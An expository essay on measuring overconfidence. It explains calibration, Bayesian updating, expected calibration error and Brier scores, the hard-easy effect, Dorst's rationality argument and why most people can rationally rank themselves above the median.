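# Measuring overconfidence in stated confidence: telling miscalibration from a rational decision to stop searching for evidence

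## What stated confidence is and what could make it too high

Overconfidence means holding a belief with more confidence than the evidence warrants. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied it by asking people how sure they are of their answers and then checking the answers. People are usually right less often than their stated confidence implies. Many researchers attribute this to poor judgment. Some of the findings could instead arise because gathering evidence takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops well short of certainty. Both explanations are also possible for language models, which can attach a probability to an answer and can often decide how long to search before giving it.

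Suppose a student is asked whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, a question from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a study of how well people judge their own knowledge. She has no idea, so she asks a friend, who says Panama. Without checking the atlas on the shelf, she answers "Panama" and puts her chance of being right at 80%. She is wrong, because the Suez Canal is more than twice as long.

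Her wrong answer doesn't show that she was overconfident or that she should have opened the atlas. Someone who is 80% sure expects to be wrong one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. To show that she was overconfident, an observer would need many more of her answers at 80%, the share of them that were right, and some idea of how reliable her friend is. Whether she stopped searching too soon depends on how things stood before she learned the result. The observer would need to know how much she stood to gain from a right answer, how much trouble it would have been to look further, and what she could have expected to find.

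### Confidence and hit rate

The student's 80% is her *stated confidence*, the probability that a person or a model reports for the truth of a given answer or claim. The *hit rate* is the share of a set of answers that are correct. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) use this term for the figure they compare with people's stated probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the hit rate. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call a person well calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the claims to which she assigns a probability of .8 turn out true, and likewise for every other probability she uses. They call her overconfident if only 70% of those claims turn out true. If 95% do, she is underconfident.

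That use of "overconfident" is standard in psychology, but the word also implies that the person was surer than her evidence allowed. *Miscalibration* is a neutral name for the gap between stated confidence and hit rate, which can arise even when her confidence fits her evidence. If the friend had been right four times in five for years and then became careless without the student knowing, the answers she gave with 80% confidence would start to be wrong too often, although she had every reason to trust him. She would be miscalibrated, but it would be odd to accuse her of bad judgment.

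Calibration is also a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a claim assigned a probability of .7 may prove false without showing that the .7 was wrong, but if someone assigns .7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, something is clearly wrong with the assessments. *The calibration question* goes further and treats calibration as a characteristic of a person's entire body of opinion, rather than her opinion about any particular event.

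### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The student might have reached 80% by combining her initial view with her friend's answer. Before she asked anyone, she thought the two canals equally likely to be the longer. That 50% is her *prior*, the probability she assigns before taking a piece of evidence into account. Suppose she knows that her friend is right four times in five on questions like this, whichever answer is true. In 50 of 100 such questions, the true answer is "Panama", and the friend says "Panama" in 40 of those. In the other 50, the true answer is "Suez", and he wrongly says "Panama" in 10. So he says "Panama" 50 times and is right in 40 of those, which gives her a *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account, of 80%.

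Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum. Multiply the prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, then divide by the overall probability of seeing that evidence:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Her final confidence depends on her prior as much as on her friend. If a half-remembered geography lesson had left her only 20% confident in Panama, the same word from the same friend would have raised her only to 50%. This follows the traditional Bayesian picture of rational belief change. As *Don’t Stop Believing* describes it, an agent keeps what she was already certain of and conditions on new evidence as it arrives.

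The calculation also shows where stated confidence can go wrong. The student may misread her evidence, for instance by treating a friend who is right three times in five as though he were right four times in five. Her prior may not match the questions she meets. She may also calculate one probability and report another, because she wants to sound decisive or because nobody has given her a reason to be careful. Any of these can put her stated confidence above her hit rate, and an observer cannot tell from the hit rate alone which one is the cause.

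### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

So far, "too sure" has meant too sure of an answer. Researchers have used "overconfidence" more loosely, and Moore and Healy (2008) sort its uses into three kinds in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*.

*Overestimation* is rating one's own performance too high. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, when she got three, has overestimated her score.

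*Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to other people. For example, a student overplaces herself if she guesses that she came top of the class when half the class did better.

*Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In Moore and Healy's example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a quiz, but 20 of them scored above five. These students are too sure that they did badly, so overprecision does not require a flattering belief about oneself.

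The canal question cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right also means overrating one's performance on that question. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation asked for confidence question by question. To avoid this problem, they asked about the score on a whole quiz. They had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, and after each quiz the students spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores. The payment rule gave students the highest expected return for reporting what they really believed.

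On the hard quizzes, the students got 0.71 questions right on average but thought they had got 1.50. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.86 right but thought they had got 8.64. The same people overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes and underestimated them on the easy ones, which is hard to explain if overestimation comes from a generally inflated view of oneself.

Moore and Healy's explanation is Bayesian. Suppose a student expects to get five questions right on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be very hard, and afterward she feels that she got about one right. She knows that this feeling is unreliable, so she combines it with her original expectation. If she gives the expectation a weight of one fifth and the feeling four fifths, her estimate is 1.8. If she did get one right, that estimate is too high, but it is reasonable given that she didn't know beforehand how hard the quiz would be.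 By the same reasoning, a student who takes a very easy quiz would underestimate her score. Anyone who looked only at hard quizzes would therefore find that people overestimate their scores.

Moore and Healy say that they do not believe people are perfect Bayesians, and that their theory predicts little about when overprecision should appear. Yet overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence in the evidence they review. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. Although a surprising quiz can explain a wrong guess about a score, it is much harder to see how it could explain ranges that are too narrow on question after question.

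### Accurate confidence and well-timed stopping

*Why teach thinking?* (Baron, 1993) describes thinking as a combination of search and inference. People look for possibilities, evidence and goals, then use what they find to judge the possibilities. Bayes' rule applies to inference. The student can use it to work out how much her friend's answer should change her confidence, but it doesn't determine whether she should have looked for more evidence by opening the atlas.

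That decision needs a *stopping rule*, which determines, from the evidence someone has seen so far, whether she should gather more. Examples are "keep looking until I am 95% sure" and the cruder "ask one friend, then answer." Baron argues that search is itself an action with benefits and drawbacks, so the usual standards for good decisions apply to it. Someone who keeps searching after the expected drawbacks outweigh the expected benefits ends up worse off. People can think too much as well as too little, so always requiring certainty would be a bad rule.

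We can ask whether 80% was the right figure for the student's evidence and whether she stopped collecting evidence at the right time, and the answers can differ. Suppose her friend is right four times in five and a correct answer wins $100. Her evidence supports exactly 80%, but it was foolish not to check the atlas, since a glance would have raised her chance of winning from 80% to nearly 100%. Now suppose the friend is right only three times in five, the student knows this, and nothing depends on the answer. She was sensible not to check the atlas, but her 80% is still 20 points too high.

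Philosophers have argued over whether irresponsible inquiry can make a belief unjustified. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on how well it fits the evidence the person has at the time, however she came by it. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and is so absorbed in his own success that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith says the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified because he behaved irresponsibly. Feldman and Conee disagree. They argue that if he noticed a senior colleague objecting, that is evidence against his theory and he should take it into account. If he noticed nothing, his evidence hasn't changed, so his belief is as justified as it was before the talk, even though he lacked intellectual integrity.

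Some philosophers disagree and think that a person who neglects to gather evidence is open to the same kind of criticism as one who misreads it. This dispute is largely about how to classify the fault, and the physicist's confidence and his inattention need separate assessments whichever side is right. *Inquiry and the epistemic* reaches a similar position, arguing that the traditional norms on belief and the norms on inquiry are answers to different types of question.

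In practice, the two faults mix. Someone who reads weak evidence as strong will think there is little left to learn, and so will tend to stop searching early. Baron describes a subtler mixture. People often choose what to read because it agrees with them, then revise their beliefs as though the material had reached them at random. The error in their confidence comes from failing to discount the material for this one-sided selection, rather than from the selection itself.

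### Why the tests use many answers and many people

One wrong answer is compatible with almost any level of skill, and a handful of answers is only slightly more informative. If the student is perfectly calibrated and gives five answers at 80%, she still has about a one in four chance of getting three or fewer right. With 100 independent answers at 80%, a calibrated person would be close to certain to get more than 60 right, so an observer who saw a hit rate of 60% or less could be fairly sure that the student was miscalibrated.

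Judging whether she stopped searching at the right time also requires repeated cases, for a similar reason. The value of opening the atlas is an average over what she might find there, and a single outcome shows only one of those possibilities. To test whether students stop too soon, an experimenter could let some stop when they like, make others keep looking, and compare the extra winnings with the cost of the extra search.

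The student also can't tell whether her confidence is too high by examining herself. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) shows that a forecaster with coherent probabilities will expect to be well calibrated. She derives that expectation from the same beliefs she is trying to check, so she can't use it to test them.

Few people will answer hundreds of questions, so researchers usually pool answers from many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues accept that this is often necessary, but they insist that calibration is essentially a property of individuals, and they name two dangers. First, pooling hides differences between people. If half a group is right 95% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and the other half is right 65% of the time, the group as a whole will look perfectly calibrated. Second, when a great many people answer only a few questions, they may share the same mistake.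 If a thousand people are asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, a large number may wrongly choose Ireland. The researcher then has a thousand answers but only one question's worth of independent evidence, and the result may reflect the choice of question more than anyone's judgment.

Self-rankings need a group for a different reason. No more than half of a group can be above its median, so if 70 people out of 100 say they are in the top half, at least 20 of them are mistaken. The count does not show which people are mistaken, or that any of them reasoned badly, since under some conditions most of a group can each have good grounds for thinking they are probably above the median. Averages can also make people look more accurate than they are. *Overconfidence is universal?* had people from four populations predict how they would rank on an empathy test, both before and after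 taking it. Most of the samples looked roughly accurate the second time by the traditional measure, which subtracts 50% from the predicted rank. The study warns against taking that result at face value, so it also compares people's predictions with how they actually did.

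## How calibration tests compare confidence with accuracy

Most calibration studies use questions with two possible answers. Dorst (2023) ran a small study of this kind in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*. He listed all 190 pairs of the 20 most populous US cities and recruited 200 US residents online. Each participant saw 20 random pairs and one attention check. For each pair, they picked the city they thought had more people within its limits, then rated their confidence in that choice from 50% to 100%.

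The scale starts at 50% because a person guessing between two cities can expect to be right half the time. If she thinks her answer is less than 50% likely to be right, she should pick the other city.

The researcher then groups the answers by stated confidence, with those around 60% in one group, those around 70% in another, and so on, and works out the hit rate in each group. Plotting hit rate against stated confidence produces a *calibration curve*. For a perfectly calibrated person, the curve is a diagonal line. Where the curve falls below the diagonal, people are right less often than their stated confidence implies.

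The quickest way to compare confidence with accuracy is to subtract the hit rate from mean confidence. Dorst's participants were 79.8% confident on average and got 68.0% of the answers right, a gap of 11.8 percentage points.

### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose the student from the canal example answers 40 questions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate | Confidence minus hit rate |
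|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | −10 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +15 points |

Write cᵢ for her confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N answers in all,

gap = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ = 0.75 − 0.675 = 0.075

She looks overconfident by 7.5 points. But that figure understates her errors, because her underconfidence at 50% has cancelled some of her overconfidence elsewhere. *Expected calibration error*, a score that researchers also apply to language models, prevents this by dropping the sign of each group's gap before averaging. If group k has nₖ answers, a mean confidence of cₖ and a hit rate of hₖ, then

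ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |cₖ − hₖ| = (0.25 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.125

Dropping the sign also stops chance deviations from cancelling, so in a small sample almost everyone looks miscalibrated. Someone who calls ten fair coin tosses and says 50% each time has exactly the right confidence, but she will usually get more or fewer than five right. Her expected calibration error would average about 0.12.

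The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An answer at 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The student scores 0.23. Saying 50% to everything would have scored 0.25 regardless of the answers. When all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the score splits into three parts, where h is the overall hit rate:

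Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − hₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(hₖ − h)² + h(1 − h) ≈ 0.016 − 0.006 + 0.219

The calibration term, on the left, is the average squared gap between confidence and hit rate. The middle term improves her score to the extent that the answers she is surer of are right more often. The last term depends only on how many answers she got right. If she had said 67.5% every time, her calibration term would have been zero and her Brier score would have improved to 0.219. But a listener would not have known which of her answers to rely on, so good calibration alone doesn't make someone's confidence useful.

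### Asking for intervals

For questions about a quantity, such as a country's population, rather than a choice between two answers, researchers ask for an interval, the narrowest range that a person is 90% confident contains the true figure. Moore and Healy's review found overprecision in these intervals. Dorst and Mandelkern write in an essay that 40 to 60% of such intervals contain the true figure, and that people almost never make them too wide.

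Dorst and Mandelkern accept that the intervals are too narrow but doubt that they express what people believe. In one study they describe, people gave 99% intervals that were about as wide as their 75% intervals, which would be very strange if they were reporting genuine probabilities. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and, when asked how many of the ten were right, answered six on average.

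One explanation for why people's intervals miss too often is that people treat a request for an interval like an everyday question, and make a guess that balances accuracy against informativeness. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If a friend asks who will win, "Joe" is a sensible reply, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. "Joe or Don" is more likely to be right but less informative. Similarly, "60 to 80 million" is a more informative answer about the population of the United Kingdom than "50 to 100 million", so people narrow the range and accept a greater risk of missing. Confidence ratings don't involve this tradeoff, because "95%" rules out no more alternatives than "50%" does. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated agents with perfectly calibrated probabilities who guessed in this way, and the agents' intervals missed far too often.

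The reward for being informative explains some of the overconfidence but probably not all of it. One cited study asked people for 80% intervals in two ways. When people named the whole range at once, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they named the lower and upper limits separately, which should remove the reward for being informative, the figure rose to 57%. The change of method cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 41 points to 23.

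A commenter on the essay argued that it isn't rational to give a guess when asked for a 90% interval, if participants understand the request and earn more by being calibrated. Dorst replied that most studies don't pay people in a way that rewards honest intervals. Paying for every interval that contains the truth encourages enormous ranges. If the researcher pays for getting nine out of ten right, a participant can give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong.

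A better payment rule charges each participant for the width of her interval, plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the upper limit by one unit then costs her one unit, but saves her 20 if the truth lies above the limit. She does best to raise it until she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so her best strategy is to report the interval she is 90% sure contains the truth. Dorst accepts that if people still gave intervals that were too narrow under a sound payment rule, this would be evidence of irrationality, at least in that task.

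### Selected questions, random error and hidden difficulty

Two-choice tests avoid the trouble with informativeness, but they can show a gap when nobody has misjudged anything.

The simplest cause of a gap between confidence and accuracy is the choice of questions. Suppose a student is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and 800 of them are right. If a researcher leaves out half of the questions the student would get right because they seem too easy, 400 of the remaining 600 answers are right. The student's accuracy falls to 67% while her confidence stays at 80%, so the selection alone creates a 13-point gap.

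In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that researchers should avoid a biased selection of questions by drawing them at random from a natural domain. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), an earlier draft of Dorst's argument, shows what can happen otherwise. Dorst made up trivia questions, noted which way he was inclined to guess, and discarded those he got right. The 50 people who took the resulting test were 64% confident on average and got 44% right, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

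His later city study did use random pairs, and the overall gap was still 11.8 points, so biased selection of pairs can't explain it. The subject itself may still have been misleading, since the question was about the population within city limits. San Jose has more people within its limits than Seattle, but anyone who judged by fame or by the size of the surrounding urban area would pick Seattle.

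Random error in people's responses can also distort a calibration curve. Suppose the student is really 60% sure of half her answers and 80% sure of the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, but one time in four she writes down the wrong one of the two numbers. Of the answers she marks 80%, she is really 80% sure of three quarters and 60% sure of one quarter, so their hit rate is 75%. Likewise, the answers she marks 60% have a hit rate of 65%. She looks overconfident at 80% and underconfident at 60% only because of these slips.

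The same random errors can also look like underconfidence. If a researcher takes the questions that the respondent has an 80% chance of answering correctly and averages her stated confidence, the result is 75%. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noticed that two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions by averaging in different ways. Researchers found underconfidence when they averaged people's stated probabilities at each level of objective probability, and overconfidence when they averaged outcomes at each level of stated confidence. Accurate judgments with random error added can produce both results.

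Slips that raise and lower the student's stated confidence equally don't change her average. Slips at the ends of the scale do, because they can go in only one direction. Someone who is guessing blindly should say 50%, the bottom of the scale, so any slip will push that number up. Noise alone can therefore make people look overconfident on a hard test with many blind guesses, or underconfident on an easy test with many certainties.

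Researchers disagree about how much of the real gap comes from noise. Dorst notes that later tests of how much people's reports vary suggest that reporting errors are not enough to explain the miscalibration. Harvey (1997) complains that people who attribute overconfidence to randomness seem to be using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. The city study gives some support to these doubts. Its participants' stated confidence averaged 80%, well away from either end of the scale, and reporting errors alone probably could not have raised that average by 12 points.

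Mixing easy and hard questions can make test results misleading even when every question is representative and nobody makes a careless error. Suppose an agent takes a test with 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and receives a hint about each. The hints are right 80% of the time on the easy questions and 60% of the time on the hard ones. She knows this but can't tell which questions are which, so she follows every hint and states 70% confidence in every answer. She gets 80 easy questions and 60 hard ones right, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

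If a test-taker can't tell which questions are harder, she might state 70% confidence in every answer and get 70% right overall. When a researcher sorts the questions by difficulty, the test-taker looks 10 points overconfident on the hard half, where she got 60% right, and 10 points underconfident on the easy half, where she got 80% right. But 70% was the best estimate anyone could have made from her evidence, and the researcher found fault with it only by using information she didn't have. If the hard questions had carried some sign of their difficulty, such as two cities that everyone knows are close in size, stating 70% for every answer would have meant ignoring evidence.

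Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*, and many of them have cited it as evidence that people fail to adjust for difficulty. It was very strong in Dorst's study. On the questions that fewer than 75% of participants got right, mean confidence was 75.1% and the hit rate was 45.2%. On the easier questions, confidence was 84.7% and the hit rate was 92.1%. But sorting questions by how many people got them wrong necessarily puts most of the errors in the hard group. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions under which the effect appears and concluded that all types of judges show it almost all the time. If so, the effect provides very little evidence about whether someone is a good judge.

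Stopping a search early is not one of these causes, because an agent who has a correct prior and reads her evidence correctly is right as often as her stated confidence implies, no matter when she chooses to stop.

### When miscalibration is evidence of irrationality

To infer irrationality from miscalibration, a researcher also needs to know how much confidence people's evidence justified. Dorst says that none of the studies he cites treats this justified confidence as a separate quantity. The researchers assume that rational people would be calibrated on the test, and compare everyone with the diagonal line, where confidence equals accuracy.

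He uses a parable to explain when this assumption is reasonable. Long ago, Mary owned a collection of coins, each with its own bias and with markings from which an expert could tell the bias. She tossed the coins many times and recorded each toss on a stone tablet, with a drawing of the coin's markings on one side and the outcome on the other. The coins have since disappeared, and nobody can read the markings until Bianca announces that she can.

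We can test her without being able to read the markings ourselves. For each tablet we draw at random, we show her the marked side, ask her to call heads or tails and state her confidence, then turn the tablet over. If 79% of her calls at 80% confidence are right, that is good evidence that she can read the markings. If only 60% are right, she is probably overestimating the coins' biases.

The test works because of two facts about coins. If we knew that a coin had an 80% chance of landing heads, we would be 80% confident in heads. And once we knew the biases, learning how one coin landed would tell us nothing about another. For a calibration study to reveal rationality in the same way, an observer has to be able to treat rational confidence as she would treat the bias of a coin. Take all the answers in which someone is 80% confident, and let R be the average confidence that her evidence supports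 in those answers. Dorst's two conditions are:

Under *Deference*, if the observer learned that R = x, she should be x confident in each answer. In symbols, P(gᵢ | R = x) = x, where gᵢ is the claim that answer i is right.

*Independence*: given that R = x, learning whether some of the answers are right shouldn't change the observer's confidence in the others.

Deference is plausible when the person taking the test knows everything relevant that the observer knows, and more. It fails when the observer has extra information, for instance if she knows that the student's friend has become careless but the student doesn't know this. A researcher who has deliberately picked tricky questions is in a similar position, because he knows before the test begins that the obvious answer will often be wrong.

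Events can fail to be independent even when nobody has secret information. Suppose an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, yet everyone involved knows that you will be badly miscalibrated, since either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) had already shown something closely related. When a person with coherent probabilities gets no feedback, she expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that nobody had tested whether this condition was met, but guessed that the findings of widespread overconfidence would still hold.

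Philosophers disagree about whether Deference holds even in ideal conditions. If the same evidence can justify different levels of confidence in different people, an observer with more cautious standards needn't adopt the confidence that was rational for someone else. Deference can also fail if a rational person may be unsure what her own evidence supports. Dorst leaves open whether calibration studies could be justified on either view.

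When both conditions hold, miscalibration can be strong evidence. Suppose Calvin has given 50 answers at 80% confidence, and an observer initially thinks that R is equally likely to be 60%, 61%, or any other whole percentage up to 99%. Call Calvin substantially overconfident if R is below 75%. The observer starts out 37.5% confident that he is, since 15 of the 40 possibilities are below that line. She then learns that 70% of the answers, or 35 out of 50, are right. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible value t is proportional to

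t³⁵ × (1 − t)¹⁵

Values near 70% gain the most. Adding up the values below 75%, she should now be 78% confident that Calvin is substantially overconfident.

### How the overall hit rate can reverse the inference

In a real study, the researcher also learns how many questions Calvin got right on the whole test. Suppose he did unexpectedly badly. Calvin didn't know this when he answered, so it is extra information that weakens Deference. Even if the evidence supported 80% confidence in each of the 50 answers, the researcher should now expect fewer than 80% of them to be right.

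Dorst supposes, as an illustration, that the low hit rate lowers her confidence in the answers by ten points at every value of R. If R is 80%, she now expects 70% of the answers to be right, and 70% were. Her confidence that Calvin is substantially overconfident falls from 37.5% to 22%, and her confidence that he is about right, with R between 75% and 85%, rises from 27.5% to 61%. With this adjustment, the 35 correct answers that had suggested overconfidence become evidence that he is about right.

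The reversal depends on the assumption that a low hit rate isn't itself a sign of irrationality. Dorst defends this assumption by arguing that overconfident people usually still choose the answer their evidence better supports. If the student trusts her friend too much, she says "Panama" with 80% confidence when she should have said it with 60%. She would have answered "Panama" in either case, so correcting her confidence wouldn't change her hit rate. According to all the main theories of miscalibration, people are, on average, surer of the answers that deserve more confidence. On a two-choice question, that is enough for them to pick the better-supported answer most of the time.

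This is persuasive when people correctly judge which way the evidence points but exaggerate its strength. It is less persuasive when they overlook evidence or misread its direction, because then poor reasoning lowers the hit rate too. Dorst recognises this problem in the 2020 draft. If the observer already knows that a rational person would have done reasonably well on the test, a low score is strong evidence that Calvin's opinions are at fault. That evidence may outweigh the adjustment to Deference, in which case the ordinary conclusion that he is overconfident can stand.

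So a researcher needs to work out how far from the diagonal a rational person would be on the same test. Dorst proposes simulating Bianca to find out. In his simplest version, she reads every coin perfectly, and the biases range evenly from 50% to 100%. Across all the simulated tests she is perfectly calibrated. But on the tests where only 60% of her calls are right, her average confidence is 72.7%, and on those where 90% are right, it is 77%. She can see when a test contains many weakly biased coins and lower her confidence accordingly, but she can't predict when she will be unlucky.

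In these simulations, the perfect version of Bianca matched confidence to accuracy better than the participants in the city study did. If the model was right, the participants fell well short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with the diagonal would suggest. When Dorst added random error to Bianca's readings, the simulations fit the participants' results much more closely. The best fit was at an error of 0.3, the largest he had allowed, which is 30 percentage points on a scale only 50 points long. People who are rational on average but wrong by that much on individual questions are not reasoning very well.

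Chance was also very unlikely to produce such a low score on the hard questions. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, and the real rate was 45.2%. Dorst therefore supposed that people's evidence is more misleading about some subjects than about others. In his revised model, Bianca visits archives where the tablets show more or fewer heads than the coins' biases would lead her to expect. With some random error added, this model fits the data closely. He notes that he thought of applying it only after seeing the results and had not preregistered it, so the fit deserves less weight.

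He uses the same reasoning to question the evidence from intervals. Giving a 90% interval for the length of the Amazon means claiming with 95% confidence that the river is at least as long as the lower limit, and with 95% confidence that it is at most as long as the upper one. In his simulations of a hard test, no more than about 75% of a rational person's 95% claims are true. At that rate, each limit would be wrong at least about 25% of the time. Both limits can't be wrong at once, so even a rational person's intervals would miss at least about half the time. But he takes for granted that interval questions are hard in the relevant way, and the 75% comes from models that already include random error or misleading evidence.

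A researcher can explain any amount of overconfidence by assuming enough misleading evidence, but this explanation can be tested. In Dorst's model, evidence is too weak on some subjects and too strong on others, and the differences average out. If this variation fully explains the overconfidence, people who look overconfident about cities should look underconfident about some other subjects, and the gap between confidence and accuracy should shrink towards zero as researchers pool questions from many randomly chosen subjects. If a large gap remains, variation between subjects can't account for it, and it becomes more likely that people read too much into their evidence.

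## Why most people can rationally rank themselves above the median

Researchers also look for overconfidence in how people rank themselves against others, and the best-known example is about drivers. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked groups in Sweden and the United States to compare their driving with that of the others in the experiment. Some rated how safely they drove and others how skilfully. He acknowledged that this was difficult because they didn't know everyone in the room, and asked each person to choose one of ten bands, from the bottom 10% of the group to the top 10%.

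Among the Swedes, 77% placed themselves above the median for safety and 69% for skill, compared with 88% and 93% among the Americans. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. Of those who answered the version closest to Svenson's, 93% put themselves above the median for safety and 91% for skill.

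Psychologists call this the *better-than-average effect*, and most of them infer that people overrate themselves. Many of these drivers must have been wrong about their rank, but they may still have judged their evidence correctly.

### Drivers who learn from their accidents

Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, show how the effect can arise in a *rational population*, a group of people who start from the true distribution of ability, update by Bayes' rule and report truthfully. Imagine 150 drivers, of whom 50 have low skill, 50 medium and 50 high. Over some period, a low-skilled driver has a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver 2/5, and a high-skilled driver no chance at all. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows her own skill, so each driver starts by giving a probability of 1/3 to each level. Then they all drive, with these results:

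| Skill | Drivers | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 90 |

A driver who has had no accident knows that she is one of the 90 in the last column. Since 50 of them have high skill, she gives herself a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. Bayes' rule produces the same answer:

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

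An accident-free driver gives a probability of 5/9 to having high skill, 1/3 to medium and 1/9 to low. The median driver has medium skill, so she thinks she is probably better than the median. She estimates her own accident risk at 2/9, below the population average of 2/5. All 90 accident-free drivers can reason this way, so 60% of the population rank themselves above the median.

Of the 90 drivers who rank themselves above the median, 50 are right and 40 are wrong. Each of them thought there was a 4/9 chance that she was no better than the median driver, and 4/9 of 90 is 40, so they are wrong as often as they expected to be.

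The other 60 drivers give themselves a 2/3 chance of having low skill, a 1/3 chance of medium and no chance of high. Averaging over everyone, the probability of having high skill is

(90 × 5/9 + 60 × 0) / 150 = 1/3

The averages for medium and low skill also come to 1/3, so the population's beliefs match the true distribution even though its rankings don't. The same is true of any large rational population. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, express this condition as a test. If rᵢ is the probability that person i gives to being in the top share y of a group of n people, a rational population must satisfy

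(1/n) Σ rᵢ = y

Rational people's probabilities of being in the top half must average 50%. A ranking doesn't show this because it doesn't record how sure anyone is. The 60 drivers who had accidents are certain that they aren't better than the median, while the other 90 think they probably are but are less sure. Counting "above" and "below" answers gives all of them equal weight.

Most people can rationally rank themselves above the median only if people are uncertain about their own skill. Benoît and Dubra prove that if everyone in a rational population knew her skill exactly, no more than half could place themselves above the median. They argue that a majority ranking themselves above the median is no evidence of overconfidence, but they don't claim that real people are free of it.

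### How high a rational population can rank itself

The majority can be much larger than 60%. Suppose one person in a group of 100 learns that she is in the bottom half, and the others learn only that they aren't that person. Of the remaining 99, 50 are in the top half, so each has about a 50.5% chance (50/99) of being in it. Ninety-nine people out of 100 can therefore say that they are probably in the top half. If the hundredth said so too, the average probability would be above 50%, which is impossible for a rational population.

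Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of people short of 100% can rationally rank themselves above the median. This can happen with evidence as ordinary as a single pass-or-fail test that everyone takes and that more able people are more likely to pass.

Stronger claims are subject to a limit. Suppose a share x of the population each give a probability of at least q to being in the top share y. Those people alone contribute at least qx to the population's average probability, which has to equal y. So

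qx ≤ y

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, illustrate the limit with ten people about to take a maths test. At most six of them can be right to give themselves at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top three, because if seven were right, an average of at least 3.5 people would finish in the top three. If a brief conversation reveals that six have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four studied it only at school, each of the six can reasonably expect an even chance of a top-three place.

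To apply the limit to a survey, we need to know what people mean by their rankings. They may be reporting their *median belief*, the level they think they have an even chance of reaching or beating. Then q is 1/2, and the share of people who rationally place themselves in a top group can be at most twice the share who belong there. For example, up to 20% of people can rationally place themselves in the top 10%. The median self-ranking can be as high as the 75th percentile, but no higher.

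People may instead report their *mean belief*, the rank that matches their average expected ability. The two can conflict. Benoît and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. He is probably above the median IQ of 100, but his mean estimate is 97. He could reasonably call himself either above or below average.

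When people report their mean belief, the limit disappears. Suppose 990 people out of 1,000 would score 50 on a test, five would score 0 and five would score 100. The bottom five learn that they would score 0, and the other 995 learn only that they aren't among those five. Each of the 995 then has an expected score of 50,000/995, or about 50.25. That is higher than the true scores of the bottom five and the 990 in the middle, so 99.5% of the population can rank their expected score above 99.5% of the population. Benoît and Dubra prove in their draft that any distribution of rankings could come from a rational population whose members report in this way, if the researcher can assume a lopsided distribution of ability.

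Reporting the average of one's possible ranks is different from reporting the rank of an average score. Ranks in a population always average to the 50th percentile, so if rational people reported the average of their possible ranks, their answers would also have to average to the 50th percentile. Whether people's answers are evidence of a mistake can therefore depend on a small difference in how they understand the question.

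*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), the published version, keeps the general conclusion that better-than-average data alone can't show overconfidence, and identifies other data that can. Benoît and colleagues describe the qx ≤ y limit as essentially a corollary of a theorem in that article.

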